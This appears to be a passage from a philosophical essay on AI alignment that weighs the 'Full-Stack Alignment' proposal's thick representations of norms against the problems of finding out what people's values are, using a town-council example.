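*Full-Stack Alignment* extends the argument from AI systems to the organisations and institutions around them. As Kanwal and Tran describe it, the proposal treats values as structures that span these levels, and calls for "thick" representations of norms, roles and obligations that keep their meaning from one level to the next. A survey records the resident's answer only as a no, while a thicker record might state that she feels obliged to feed her neighbours, that she does so through the bakery, and that a monthly payment wouldn't replace it. The council could then look for a plan that preserves the obligation, and would have a reason to change its own procedures if they couldn't take such answers into account. Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal is largely descriptive, because it doesn't supply the mechanisms for training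 or controlling a system that would keep values coherent across levels.

A broader reply is that someone has to find out what the norms and values are. If the council asks residents what they owe each other in a town without employers, the residents may give one answer on the phone and another after a month of meetings. The wording of the question and the choice of participants can distort answers about duties as easily as answers about wishes. A negotiation also needs a rule for deciding when people have agreed and what happens if they don't.

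Defenders of norms can answer that societies don't learn norms only from surveys. Nurses have worked out through long practice what they owe their patients, and a newcomer can learn those duties and argue about them without polling anyone. This is a good answer for existing roles, but it helps less with a transformed future, because many of the town's norms about work developed when somebody had to bake the bread. People could keep the norm that everyone should contribute, reinterpret it to include looking after a neighbour, or drop it, and past practice doesn't settle which they should do.

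Norms are therefore a more convincing guide to how the AI should behave while the town decides than to what the town should become. A clerk's duties can forbid presenting the council with a misleading scenario, but even an honest clerk has to ask the council whether to order the machines.
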